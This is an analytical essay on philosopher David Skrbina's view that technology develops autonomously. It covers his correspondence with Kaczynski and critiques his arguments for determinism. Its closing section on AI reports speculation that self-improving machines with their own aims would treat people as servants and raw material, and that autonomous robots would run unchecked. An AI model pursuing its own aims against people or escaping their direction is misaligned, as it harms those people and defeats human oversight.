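# David Skrbina on technology as an autonomous force and the case against it

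## Who David Skrbina is and the tradition he writes in

David Skrbina (born 1960) is an American philosopher who works on mind, technology and the environment. He argues that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, largely independent of what people intend, an idea known as autonomous technology. He thinks people are losing what control they had over the technological system and cannot reform it, so they should dismantle it without violence over roughly a century. *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015) is his main statement of the case. Outside philosophy he is better known for his long exchange of letters with Theodore Kaczynski, the mail bomber known as the Unabomber, and for helping to publish Kaczynski's prison writings.

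Skrbina's position is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own rules and shapes society more than society shapes it. Since the 1980s, scholars of technology have mostly preferred the social construction of technology, the view that social groups and their choices determine which technologies arise and what they become. This leaves Skrbina something of an outsider. In *metaphysics of technology and panpsychism*, an interview with Richard Marshall that followed the 2015 book, he said that there were "virtually no philosophical critics of technology today", and he dismissed well-known philosophers of technology such as Albert Borgmann and Andrew Feenberg as too lukewarm to count. He draws mostly on older critics.

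### From mathematics to philosophy

Skrbina studied mathematics, science and computing at the University of Michigan in the early 1980s and finished a master's degree in applied mathematics there in the mid-1990s. He told Marshall that he turned to philosophy partly through reading Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* and the social critics Theodore Roszak and Ivan Illich, but mostly through his friendship with Henryk Skolimowski, a philosopher who combined a critique of technology with an ecological philosophy of his own. Through Skolimowski's contacts, Skrbina enrolled at the University of Bath in England, where he completed a PhD in 2001 on panpsychism, the view that mind is present to some degree in all things. He still defends a strong version of this view, which covers every object and every collection of objects, including machines.

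Skrbina first encountered the critique of technology as an undergraduate. In 2019 he told the physicist Stephen Hsu, host of the podcast *Manifold*, that he had read *The Technological Society*, by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, very carefully in the 1980s, "well before the Unabomber spree started". The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, had already set off his first bomb in 1978, but the public learned of his motive only in the 1990s. Skrbina's doubts about technology therefore predate anything he could have read by Kaczynski.

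Skrbina began teaching at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus in 2003. He wanted to teach a course in the philosophy of technology, found that no campus of the university had ever offered one, and created it himself. He was a senior lecturer from 2003 to 2018, according to the biography published with *Anti-Technology and the Unabomber with David Skrbina* (2022), a podcast interview whose hosts invited listeners to join his "Anti-Tech Collective". His rank was lecturer, though interviewers often call him a professor, as Hsu did in 2019, after Skrbina had left the post.

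### Butler, Ellul and the idea of autonomous technology

The idea that machines develop along a line of their own is at least as old as Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. (Skrbina gives that date in print but said 1859, the year of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, in an interview.) Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. He observed that machines had advanced enormously from the lever to the steamship, while plants and animals had barely changed in the same time. Machines cannot breed, but he argued that people serve the same purpose by building, improving and tending them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well kept but no longer in charge. His advice, which Skrbina quotes in the introduction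 to Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), was that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". Butler added that if this was already impossible, people's servitude had already begun.

Skrbina calls Butler's essay the first unequivocal attack on the technological system, but "unequivocal" is too strong. Butler liked to argue both sides of a question, and in 1865 he published a companion piece, "Lucubratio Ebria", that treated machines as extra limbs that enlarge human powers.

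Ellul's book, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, is a serious study of what he called technique, meaning all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient available in their time. Technique includes power looms, bookkeeping, advertising and military drill.

Ellul argued that technique is self-augmenting because each advance supplies the means for advances elsewhere and also creates problems that only more technique can solve. Cars bring traffic, and traffic calls for signals, traffic police and planners. Thousands of engineers and administrators each make some small improvement, and the total keeps growing though nobody plans it. He also argued that technique is autonomous. Once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have hardly any choice left to make, and a firm or an army that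 refuses the better method on moral grounds loses to a rival that adopts it. Law, morals and politics then adjust to the technique. In his foreword to the American edition, Ellul allowed that his forecast could be upset by a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the threat and resolved to change course.

In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski explains what such autonomy means. He writes that nobody doubts people can decide at a given moment what to do with a particular item of technology, but that they cannot control the overall development of technology or its long-term consequences for society. A successful ban on one pesticide is therefore no evidence against the thesis, so the thesis is hard to refute by example and about as hard to test. Skrbina puts it less strongly. He told Hsu that technology "seems to be in a semi-autonomous state right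 now", and that people, above all governments and armies, still have a controlling role in how it evolves.

The third major influence on Skrbina is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Skrbina told Marshall that Heidegger was right to see technology as dangerous and beyond human control, but complained that Heidegger had put nearly all of this into a single obscure essay and had taken most of the central ideas from Friedrich Dessauer and Friedrich Juenger without saying so.

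### The letters to Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who gave up a post at Berkeley and moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995, he mailed or planted bombs that killed three people (Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray) and injured 23 others. The *Washington Post* printed his anti-technology manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995 to stop the bombings, and his brother recognised the style. Kaczynski was arrested in April 1996 and spent the rest of his life in custody.

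While collecting readings for his new course, Skrbina thought any survey of recent critics had to include the manifesto. He also wanted to know what its author, Kaczynski, now thought. Kaczynski had been out of the news for six or seven years, and Skrbina was not sure he was alive. In late 2003 Skrbina sent a letter with a few questions to the prison in Colorado, expecting no reply. About two weeks later he received a one-page handwritten note, and about two weeks after that a handwritten letter of some twenty pages that addressed all his questions.

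Skrbina told Hsu that he and Kaczynski had exchanged well over 120 letters by 2019; other counts go above 150. They had never met. Both had studied mathematics at Michigan, roughly three decades apart, which Skrbina considers a coincidence. He had told Kaczynski at the start that he had no real interest in his life, trial or motives, only in how the technological system works and what to do about it. Kaczynski also preferred to discuss that, so when Hsu's co-host asked why he had gone on bombing for years without explaining himself, Skrbina could only guess. He said the bombing may have begun as an ill-defined way of striking back, and Kaczynski may have seen only later that notoriety could serve his critique.

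### Who did what in *Technological Slavery*

Skrbina told NBC News, in *Tech vs. society*, that by 2005 Kaczynski's prison essays and letters contained enough material for a book, and that he suggested they publish it. They spent two years looking for an American publisher. Each time, the first person they approached was keen, but the management said no a few weeks later. A small Swiss publisher eventually took the book.

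| Year | Title | Publisher | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *The Road to Revolution* | Editions Xenia, Switzerland | 400 copies in English, and a French edition |
| 2010 | *Technological Slavery* | Feral House, Washington State | Revised and enlarged, with an introduction by Skrbina |
| 2019 | *Technological Slavery*, Volume One | Fitch & Madison, Arizona | Third edition, with new notes and appendices |
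| 2022 | *Technological Slavery*, Volume One | Fitch & Madison, Arizona | Fourth edition, without Skrbina's introduction |

Kaczynski was unhappy with the early versions. He wrote that the Xenia edition was full of errors, that he disliked the title *Technological Slavery*, and that he was "deeply dissatisfied" with a collection he had rushed into print. He feared that the government would confiscate his papers or that the Bureau of Prisons would cut off his mail.

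Skrbina proposed Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, helped to look for a publisher, and wrote *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (2010), the introduction to the 2010 edition. Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, an online encyclopaedia entry, wrongly calls him the editor of the 2022 edition, and Hsu was also wrong to suggest to him that he was "writing books with" Kaczynski. The title pages carry Kaczynski's name alone. Kaczynski's letters to Skrbina fill nearly a hundred pages of the 2010 edition, which leaves out Skrbina's side of the exchange. In the latest edition, *Technological Slavery* (2022), the section has nine letters from January 2004 to July 2005, a sample from the first year and a half of a much longer correspondence. Kaczynski ranks these letters as the most important part of the book after the manifesto, and he thanks Skrbina for questions and arguments that made him write down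 ideas he "had been incubating for years". For the revision itself, he chiefly thanks his researcher, Susan Gale.

### *Confronting Technology* and the age of the ideas

The course at Dearborn also produced a textbook, the anthology *Confronting Technology*. It began as a pack of readings Skrbina gave his students, with critiques of technology from the ancient Greeks to recent critics, including Kaczynski. The arrangement reflects a claim Skrbina made to Hsu, that the ideas are "very old ideas which go back thousands of years" and did not originate with Kaczynski.

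Skrbina traces the same lineage in his introduction to Kaczynski's 2010 collection. It starts with Lao Tzu, who held that the more sharpened tools the people have, the more benighted the state. Plato follows, with the warning in the *Phaedrus* that writing will breed forgetfulness, and then Rousseau's *Discourse on the Arts and Sciences* (1750), Thoreau's *Walden* and Butler. The twentieth-century figures include Heidegger, George Orwell, Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Illich.

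This only partly supports Skrbina. Suspicion of tools is ancient, but the idea that technology as a whole has a direction of its own which people cannot alter starts with Butler, about 160 years ago. Plato was worried about what one invention does to memory, and Lao Tzu about what clever tools do to a state. Kaczynski's list of forerunners is shorter and fits the idea better: Karl Marx, Butler, the Mexican thinker Samuel Ramos in 1934, and Ellul. Neither Kaczynski nor Skrbina thinks the call for revolution is old. Kaczynski writes that he knows of no conventionally published author who had openly concluded that the only way out is the collapse of technological society, and Skrbina credits him with calling for revolution as no earlier critic had.

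### Whether to engage with a murderer's ideas

In 2019 Hsu put the obvious objection to Skrbina, that by circulating Kaczynski's ideas he was serving Kaczynski's purpose. Kaczynski killed people to draw attention to those ideas, and he could hardly have asked for more than a philosopher at a leading university to spread them. The manifesto supports Hsu on the motive, since Kaczynski wrote there that "we've had to kill people" to get its message before the public with some chance of making a lasting impression.

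The philosopher Peter Ludlow, who is also sceptical of technology, made a similar point when he debated Skrbina before 400 or 500 people at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. According to NBC News, he told the audience that more than five of them had come only because Kaczynski "had killed a bunch of people", and he argued that there was nothing to learn from the manifesto.

Skrbina replies that he finds Kaczynski's tactics deplorable and has never condoned the crimes, but that an argument is no weaker because its author is in a maximum-security prison. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, he writes that prisoners keep their right to speak and that Kaczynski made no money from the book. He also points out that American public television had broadcast a documentary on John Lennon's killer, who had no ideas to offer. His main reply is that if technology threatens humanity and the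 planet, refusing to discuss it with an intelligent critic does nobody any good. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, a 2015 answer to two critics, he took up what he called "comparative morality" and opened with an American military helicopter over an Afghan village in 2013.

Skrbina is right that the truth of a claim about technology does not depend on who makes it. His answers are weaker on the objection itself, which concerns what happens when killing succeeds as a way to find readers. If the ideas are old, a teacher can assign Ellul and Butler and leave Kaczynski out. By Skrbina's own account, Kaczynski's main unique contribution is the explicit call to revolution, which is the part hardest to separate from the bombs. Skrbina also accepts that the violence achieved its purpose. In remarks to the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that the Washington Examiner reprinted in *Mich.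 Prof*, he said that the bombs gave Kaczynski "the leverage to force the publication" of the manifesto, and he called the larger cause noble.

Hsu tested the principle on the case of the gunman who had just carried out a mass shooting in New Zealand and had posted his own manifesto. Skrbina said that he knew nothing about that document and did not want to issue a blanket rule, but he came close to one. He said that some ideas mainstream society will not accept "sometimes only come to light through these sorts of extreme actions", and that people should at least look at such ideas if they are rational and well defended. A future killer who writes well could take encouragement from that. Skrbina's answer was that Kaczynski's situation was unique and would probably never recur, but he gave no grounds for this prediction.

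The book makes the separation harder than Skrbina acknowledges. He tells readers in his introduction that it "does not advocate violence" and touches on the subject only very indirectly. A few pages earlier, in the foreword, Kaczynski calls for a movement committed to practical action "without renouncing *a priori* the most extreme forms of action". The 2022 edition omits those words from the sentence.

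## The argument that technology develops by its own rules

In *The Metaphysics of Technology*, Skrbina starts from the Greeks rather than Kaczynski. He asks what technology is, what it does, and then how people should respond to it. He makes two arguments for determinism, which are easy to confuse. The metaphysical argument is that technology belongs to a universal process of creation that continues whatever people intend. The empirical argument is that people keep adopting technologies they know to be harmful, and that societies with little else in common end up with the same machines. The empirical argument is stronger and does not depend on the metaphysical one.

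### Why he wants a metaphysics

Most philosophers of technology now study particular devices in particular settings. Skrbina thinks this approach guarantees the conclusion that technology is a set of neutral tools, good or bad depending on the user. Analysing something means taking it apart and asking how the parts function, which he regards as a technological way of thinking. He therefore thinks anyone who analyses technology has a "cognitive and epistemological conflict of interest". He proposes instead what he calls synthetic metaphysics, which tries to understand a thing as a whole, allows speculation, and judges how the thing affects people and nature.

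Skrbina expects critics to call his argument pointless speculation. He replies that many of the greatest philosophers speculated, including Heraclitus, Spinoza and Whitehead, and that conventional philosophers have neglected technology, with fewer than two dozen book-length analyses in twenty years. This may justify speculating, but it gives no reason to believe his speculation over another. The charge of bias also applies to Skrbina. He writes that "every act of creation is a technological act", which would include writing a book of metaphysics.

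### All making as technê

The Greek word technê usually means craft or art, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, and logos means reason or order. Skrbina joins them into one principle. He defines technology as "mindful creation", the turning of thought into things, and argues that everything has both a technê and a logos, so that reality as a whole "is something technological". The first step of his argument is that "All coming-to-be is creation, and all creation is techne". On this view, a river delta, a bird's nest and a jet engine do not differ in kind, and people set their own products apart only because they see them from a biased position.

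The Greeks give this argument mixed support. Dave Seng of the University of Arizona summarises Skrbina's reading of them in *David Skrbina. The Metaphysics of Technology* (2016), a review in *Philosophy in Review*. Heraclitus and the early Stoics held that a divine logos, both material and mental, orders the cosmos. But Plato and Aristotle used technê only for human activity, and Aristotle separated what people make from what nature makes. Skrbina's explanation is that neither lived in a highly technological society and both saw craft as low-class manual work beneath a philosopher's attention. That might explain an oversight, but Aristotle had a reason for the distinction, which was that a natural thing such as an oak grows from a source within itself, while a bed has to be made by a carpenter.

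Skrbina could find more support in the *Timaeus*, where Plato describes the world as the work of an Artisan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the account is full of carpentry, weaving and metallurgy. But Plato's Artisan has a mind, which points to a difficulty with Skrbina's definition of technology as mindful creation. Under that definition, a river delta counts as technology only if some mind is at work in it. Skrbina can say that one is because he is a panpsychist, but most readers are not. If he drops the word "mindful", technê just means coming-to-be, so "all creation is technê" becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it.

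### The pantechnikon and the growth of order

The second step extends this to the universe. Skrbina calls it a pantechnikon, a single process of making that produces order everywhere. In his account, this process drives evolution and builds order, complexity and intelligence, and order prevails in the long run. Skrbina describes the view as teleological, meaning that the process has a direction or goal, and he defines increasing order as a technological process.

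In his opening chapter Skrbina says it is self-evident that some principles account for the order of the cosmos, since without them there would be chaos. Few people would deny that nature has laws, but it is much less obvious that those laws favour ever more order. According to the second law of thermodynamics, disorder in an isolated system never falls overall. Stars, crystals and living things do become more ordered, but only by exporting disorder to their surroundings. By Seng's account, Skrbina lists thermodynamics among the constants of nature that his own principle resembles. This is awkward for him because, under the second law, disorder increases over the longest run. He could defend the narrower claim that order tends to grow where energy is flowing, but that claim covers only some places at some times, not the cosmos as a whole.

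### Technology as a natural law

People are physical beings subject to physical forces, and in the third step Skrbina counts technology among those forces. He argues that technology, like gravity, is a constant of the universe and does not depend on human agency. In Seng's summary, the pantechnikon has more than human power, can determine social conditions, is fixated on energy and power, and cannot be stopped.

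Even if the first two steps were sound, this step would not follow from them. Gravity does not depend on human agency either, yet people still decide where to build a dam. A law of nature limits what people can do, but it does not determine which of the possible things they will do. To show that people cannot steer technology, Skrbina would need a law that makes particular outcomes more likely, and a general tendency towards order does not make the car more likely than the tram.

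The third step also conflicts with the first. Seng observes that people are a type of technology within the pantechnikon. If so, a parliament's decision to ban a machine is as much a part of the pantechnikon as the machine is. Skrbina's claim that technology is escaping human control depends on a distinction between human making and everything else, which he began by rejecting.

### The two phases

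The fourth step is a history in two phases. The anthropogenic phase began when people learned to control fire and make simple tools, and lasted until about 1200. Its tools served human purposes and allowed culture to flourish. In the autogenic phase, which is approaching but has not fully arrived, technology will develop itself and serve its own ends. Skrbina expects self-aware computers, tiny machines and products of biotechnology, and he expects people to become their servants and raw material.

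Skrbina's dates are loose. He links 1200 to the start of the Renaissance, which historians usually place in the fourteenth century. If the first phase ended in 1200 and the second is still to come, the eight centuries between belong to neither, and they include the whole of modern industry. In 2019 he also gave Hsu a different turning point, saying that the system really accelerates with the Industrial Revolution, when people gained sources of energy that hunter-gatherers never had, and that it then "adopts a life of its own".

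That remark suggests a much better explanation than the book's. If technology follows a universal law, the law was the same in 1100 as it is now, and the same for a stone axe as for a power station, so it cannot explain why tools served people for so long and then began to stop. Something must have changed, and cheap energy from coal and oil is a plausible candidate. But a historian could give that explanation without drawing on Heraclitus. Because the pantechnikon covers all creation equally, Skrbina has to look elsewhere to explain any particular feature of modern technology.

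### The empirical case and computers in schools

Skrbina follows his replies to critics with a chapter of three case studies, one of them on educational technology. Educational technology is a good test of the empirical argument. If known failure ever halts a technology, it should do so in schools, because they measure results and in most countries a government pays for the equipment and could stop paying.

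Larry Cuban, an education professor at Stanford, found no gains in achievement that anyone could confidently credit to wider access to computers over the previous decade. Education Next's *The Human Touch* quotes his finding at a time when spending on school computers was still heavy. The Reboot Foundation's later *Does educational technology help students learn* compares students' own reports of technology use with their scores in PISA, an international test covering more than 90 countries. It found little evidence of a benefit and some evidence of harm. Schools may give more screen time to students who are already struggling, so this correlation doesn't prove that technology does harm, but it gives little reason to buy more tablets.

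Skrbina told Hsu that technology tends to produce the opposite of what people expect, such as danger instead of safety and lost time instead of saved time. When Hsu's co-host raised educational technology as a way for leaders to mould the masses, Skrbina agreed that it is a means of control and manipulation. He added that misuse by the authorities is only the most superficial part of the critique. This is an odd example for him to accept, because if leaders put computers in classrooms to control people, the leaders are driving the change, and it can be explained without an autonomous technology.

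Poor test results also do not prove that schools are acting against their own purposes. Better learning in subjects such as mathematics and history is only one of the two reasons Education Next gives for the spending. The other is to give children the computer skills they will need in a high-tech world. A determinist can reasonably reply that this second reason supports determinism, since schools are then fitting children to the technology. But it is still a reason that parents and teachers could weigh against others.

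Some schools have changed course. Ravitch (2016), in *OECD education chief technology is doing more harm than good*, reproduces an Australian press report on the $2.4 billion that the Rudd and Gillard governments spent on laptops for schoolchildren. After the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries, found no noticeable improvement in countries that had invested heavily in such technology, Catholic schools began moving away from laptop-centred teaching. Mark Baker, the principal of one of them, said computers had been "oversold" and complained that every school in New South Wales had become a Google or an Apple school.

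The Australian case involved a government, two companies with something to sell, and a principal who saw no evidence that computers improved results. It shows that schools can adopt technology long before there is evidence that it helps, which supports the more modest half of Skrbina's argument, but it does not show that adoption is beyond anyone's control. A few schools putting their laptops away does not refute him either, because his claim is about the system as a whole.

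The political theorist Langdon Winner explains how technology can look autonomous without any cosmic principle behind it. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, summarises his idea of technological drift. People may control individual developments, but nobody controls innovation as a whole, and much of modern change consists of unintended consequences to which people simply adapt. This explains the school computers about as well as Skrbina's theory does, with far fewer assumptions.

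### Social construction and social shaping

Andrew Feenberg is the main opponent in Skrbina's chapters on determinism. (Seng calls him "Joel" in a review, probably confusing him with the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg.) In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg recalls that determinism swept the humanities after the Second World War, but that most scholars later gave it up for the view that different cultures can take up modernity in different ways.

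The case for social construction rests on close histories of how particular devices developed. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, on whose work Feenberg draws, took the bicycle as an example. In the 1870s and 1880s several designs competed. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled machine because it was fast and risky, while women and older riders wanted one that would not throw them over the handlebars. The low "safety" bicycle won out after makers added air-filled tyres to reduce vibration and found that they also made it faster. People at the time disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so there was no single standard of efficiency by which one design could win, even though the safety bicycle now seems obviously superior. Brey draws the general lesson in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that innovation does not run in a straight line from theory to application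 to use.

Feenberg extends this to politics. In *Critical Constructivism* he disputes the old argument that modern technology has "imperatives" which rule out democratic control of the economy. If different groups can shape a device, its final form does not prove that no other form was possible. One of his favourite examples is the steamboat boiler. Boilers on American steamboats exploded for decades and killed thousands of people, until Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. After that, safety was part of the definition of a boiler. This is the best reply to the claim that known harms do not stop adoption, because the harm led to a change in the technology and steamboats stayed in use. Skrbina could fairly point out that the change took decades and thousands of deaths.

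Supporters of a milder position, the social shaping of technology, think that people and technology influence each other. Technology pushes people to behave and communicate in certain ways, and people put it to uses that its designers never foresaw. These supporters take the damage from technology seriously, but think people can learn to limit it.

Skrbina rejects both positions because, by concentrating on the human role, "we miss the larger metaphysical context". Tyler Veak, a critic from the left, made a similar-sounding complaint about Feenberg. He said that Feenberg's local struggles over particular technologies ignore the world market, which absorbs everything into consumer capitalism. Feenberg sets out to answer him in *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?* Veak's objection is better than Skrbina's because he names something that could defeat a local reform and suggests how.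 Skrbina's larger context includes the reformers, the reform and whatever defeats it, so it doesn't single out what would make a reform fail.

Skrbina is also unfair to the constructivists when he says that, on their view, technology is unlikely to be a danger. The atomic bomb is dangerous even though people built it for reasons that historians can trace in detail.

*Dilemmas of Determinism* suggests that philosophers and historians have disagreed over determinism partly because they study technology at different scales. Someone who follows one workshop for ten years sees people making choices, while someone who looks at five centuries sees a trend, and both can be right. Determinism also still has some scholarly defenders, or at least people who think its critics dismissed it too quickly. Two of them make arguments that don't depend on Skrbina's pantechnikon. Swer (2023), in *'Blessed are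 the breadmakers … '*, argues that determinism is still relevant and distinguishes an optimistic kind, in which technology improves society, from a critical kind. Lawson, in *Technology, Technological Determinism and the Transformational Model of Social Activity*, thinks that the near-universal agreement against determinism hides a problem in how scholars treat technology.

### Whether "semi-autonomous" is enough

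In his 2019 interview with Hsu, Skrbina took a position much closer to social shaping than the book does. He described technology as a semi-autonomous system in which people keep a controlling role, which means that influence runs both ways. This position is not unusual, as Coiro Rodríguez and Agulles (2024) note in *Determinismo, automatismo y autonomía* that defenders of determinism often leave some room for indeterminacy. Their example is the economist Robert Heilbroner, whose "soft" determinism limits what technology can explain by bringing in politics and society.

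But Skrbina also holds that nobody can reform the technological system. Partial human control does not establish this, because a controlling role is what a reformer would want. He needs a further premise, and the interview contains two candidates. The first is that human control is shrinking. As the system gets stronger, he said, "it becomes more and more out of our control". That could well be true, but showing a trend requires measurements, and he offered none. The second is that those with the most control will always use it to press forward with technology. He told Hsu that governments and militaries are the main force behind new technology, and that their leaders either do not understand the side effects or do not care.

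This second premise is the more persuasive, since an army that falls behind its rivals is in real danger. It is also a claim about rivalry between states and not about technology as such, and states have sometimes agreed to limit their rivalry. So the weaker claim supports a good deal of alarm and a case for much tighter control. It does not by itself support giving up on reform. (The stronger claim in the book has the opposite problem, since it is hard to see how anyone could dismantle a law of nature.)

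### Seng's verdict

Few scholars have engaged with the book in print. The PhilArchive record for *The Metaphysics of Technology* lists only one review, by Seng, who is friendlier to the book than most of the objections above suggest. He calls it an important contribution that covers the history and literature of the field very well. He agrees with Skrbina that most critics of technology, with the possible exception of Heidegger, gave their criticism no metaphysical foundation, and thinks this may be the first book-length attempt to provide one. He values the book most for reopening questions that both analytic and continental philosophers had set aside, about free will, the direction of evolution, and the relation of mind to reason. He recommends it for classroom discussion.

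The first of Seng's two complaints is that Skrbina leaves out people. In the twentieth century people made extraordinary technical advances and also used technology to slaughter one another on an extraordinary scale, and Seng concludes that they must learn to use it wisely. He adds that technology has cured diseases and kept distant families in touch. He quotes the philosopher William Barrett, who thought that people mix good and evil in everything, including technology. Seng calls it "a serious mistake" to ignore the human side. This is a weak argument against determinism, because the fact that people ought to learn to control technology does not show that they can.

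The second complaint is more damaging. Skrbina accuses Ellul, Heidegger, Borgmann and others of falling into mysticism when they try to explain what technology does to society. Seng finds it hard to see how a universal, pantheistic Techne-Logos behind everything that comes into being is any less mystical. In Skrbina's defence, he argues for his principle and does not just report a vision of it. But at the crucial points he tells the reader that something is self-evident, or that ordinary analysis is too compromised to judge, which a mystic could also say.

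### What could count against it

If a country banned a machine and the ban held for two hundred years, the metaphysical version would count both the machine and the ban as products of the pantechnikon, and Skrbina would not have to revise the theory. The same would be true if the country lifted the ban a day after imposing it. No possible event would count against the theory, so no actual event, including the spread of computers through schools, can count in its favour.

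Lasting reversals would be evidence against the empirical version, and there are some. Kevin Kelly's *The Technium* describes how Japan retreated from making complex firearms for about two centuries and perfected the sword instead, though historians dispute how complete the retreat was. Japan was then largely closed to outsiders and its people fought only one another, so no foreign army took advantage of the retreat. Kelly considers such cases exceedingly rare. He says that when people suspend a technology, a more complex version usually takes its place.

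The chemicals called CFCs are a hard case for both sides. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them back, and later to phase them out, because they were destroying the ozone layer. The agreements worked, so known harm did lead governments to stop a profitable technology that was in use around the world. But people kept using refrigerators, and manufacturers switched to other synthetic chemicals. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to negotiate again to control them.

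## What the argument implies for advanced AI

Chemists designed the substitutes for CFCs, and governments could bargain with the companies that sold them. In the coming period that Skrbina calls the autogenic phase, machines would do the designing. So far, every machine has needed people to invent, build and maintain it, and has served some human purpose. A machine that improved itself would no longer need that labour, and if it also had its own aims, it would not need a human purpose either. People would then matter to the system only as servants and raw material. This is why Skrbina's history of technology ends with self-aware computers.

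The phrase "raw material" fits some physics that Skrbina sketched for Marshall. As the universe expands, a temperature difference grows between matter and radiation, and Skrbina thinks this difference works like a giant heat engine. Wherever energy is abundant, matter forms structures that exploit it. Atoms formed first, then stars, heavy elements, planets, complex molecules and life, each layer using the ones before it. Tools are the newest layer, and because evolution builds them through people, people "get swamped". On this view, people are to machines roughly what molecules are to living cells.

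Skrbina's argument does not show that machines would harm anyone. An animal's cells are also material for a larger system, and most of them do well as part of it. Skrbina needs a reason why the machines' aims would conflict with people's, and the physics does not provide one.

### What he has said about AI

Skrbina's longest discussion of AI is in *David Skrbina*, a 2018 interview with Kevin Barrett, who published a shortened version after Kaczynski's death in 2023. Skrbina seems to have made no public statement about AI since then, so his opinion of ChatGPT and its successors is unknown. He said nothing specific about AI in his 2019 interview with Hsu.

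Skrbina told Barrett that "the threat from AI is definitely real". His evidence was that Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were worried and that many such people had inside knowledge. This evidence is weak, since Hawking was a physicist with no obvious inside knowledge of the AI business. In the same answer, Skrbina dismissed the scientist James Lovelock, who also expected AI to supplant people, partly on the ground that Lovelock was getting old.

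Online videos of humanoid robots running, jumping and doing backflips shocked Skrbina, who thought that such agility combined with intelligence and autonomy could quickly cause serious trouble. He guessed that armies, which find it hard to turn recruits into willing killers, would stop trying and leave the killing to autonomous drones. He said Americans could watch drones over the Middle East with indifference but would feel differently when the drones were over Detroit. Barrett imagined a war in which each side's robots killed only the other side's leaders and so freed everybody else. Skrbina answered that the robots would still be running around, with nobody telling them what to do.

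These are two separate dangers. A drone that kills on a general's orders is doing what its owner wants, so the remedy is to control generals. Only the leaderless robots would be autonomous technology, and Skrbina did not explain how they would keep themselves supplied and repaired.

Barrett offered a better reason to expect conflict, taken from George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines*. As Barrett described Dyson's argument, machines need not be conscious to be dangerous. They will keep doing what they do, and if that uses more and more of the available energy, they will crowd out whatever else depends on it. Skrbina accepted this as a possibility, and it fits his own view that technology is fundamentally about energy.

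Skrbina was more tentative with Marshall. He listed super-intelligent AI, autonomous robots, killer drones and nanotechnology as looming problems. He then asked whether technology was truly autonomous yet, whether it soon would be, and whether people should work to prevent that, which makes sense to ask only if they can.

### What panpsychism adds

Barrett pointed out that a panpsychist cannot take comfort, as some people do, in the thought that computers lack a special spark that living things have. Skrbina agreed that "if that's true", a condition he repeated a moment later, there is a consciousness behind these systems, with "a kind of will and a belief system and a moral code" very different from the human one.

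Skrbina's main argument for panpsychism, as he gave it to Marshall, is that mind cannot come from things with no mind. If it did, then at some point in evolution two parents that experienced nothing had an offspring that experienced the world, which he regards as a miracle. The same puzzle arises in the womb, where nobody can say how many cells an embryo needs before it has experiences. He concludes that mind has existed, in some small degree, since the first physical particles. Panpsychists disagree about whether collections of objects also have minds, and his strong version holds that they do.

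If Skrbina's panpsychism is right, an AI system has a mind, but so does a pocket calculator, an unplugged computer, and the collection made up of both. That a machine has a mind is therefore no reason to fear it more than any other object. Skrbina can reply that minds differ in degree and that they grew more sophisticated as life evolved. But then he needs a theory of which kinds of physical organisation make a mind rich enough to have a will and a morality, and panpsychism doesn't provide one. He calls it a "metatheory", an account of which things have minds that is compatible with almost any account of what a mind is.

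He also has to explain how small minds add up to a large one. Critics call this the combination problem, and ask why a person has one stream of experience and not billions if every atom in a brain is aware. Skrbina told Marshall it was "more a call for details than an existential threat", and suggested that dynamical systems theory might supply them. Philosophie.ch's bibliography lists his 2011 paper on the problem, "Mind Space: Toward a Solution to the Combination Problem". Dynamical systems theory describes the whole state of a system, however many parts it has, as a single point moving through a space of possible states. That gives a panpsychist one thing to pair with one mind. But a mathematician can define such a space for any set of objects, so the method would treat even unrelated objects as a unified whole.

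It is clear which mind we mean when we talk about a person, but less clear with a large AI model, which may run on thousands of chips and hold many conversations at once. The mind could belong to each chip, the building, the program or a single conversation. On Skrbina's strong view, every physical thing on that list has a mind. He has not said which of them would have the will that people should worry about.

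One can also argue for conscious machines without panpsychism. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, notes that several leading scientific theories of consciousness allow for them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a few fairly simple changes could make a self-driving car conscious. Such theories are more useful here than Skrbina's because they count some machines as conscious and not others. Brian Tomasik's view in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014) is closer to Skrbina's. He treats consciousness as part of computation itself and regards every physical process as a computation, which leads him to a kind of panpsychism. He expects some of these minds to be too alien to imagine. That supports Skrbina's guess about an unfamiliar morality, though an alien mind need not be hostile.

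Panpsychism adds little to Skrbina's warning. If Dyson's energy-hungry machines are possible, people have reason to worry whether or not the machines have minds, and Skrbina told Barrett that the outcome would be evil from a human standpoint either way. Panpsychism also makes his history of technology less clear, because if every machine since the first lever has had a mind, machines cannot first acquire minds in the autogenic phase.

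### The "no choice" argument

Barrett suggested starting with a ban on one technology, genetic engineering that passes changes on to children. Skrbina liked the idea but predicted that "the defenders of the system" would say a competitor or an enemy was going to develop it anyway, "so we have to do it, we have no choice". He found it ironic that the same people also claim to have technology under control. He was speaking of technology in general and did not mention AI companies, but AI executives now use a version of the argument. Kevin Maloney of the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, has described how their pitch shifted in a few years from curing cancer to national interest and a contest between civilisations.

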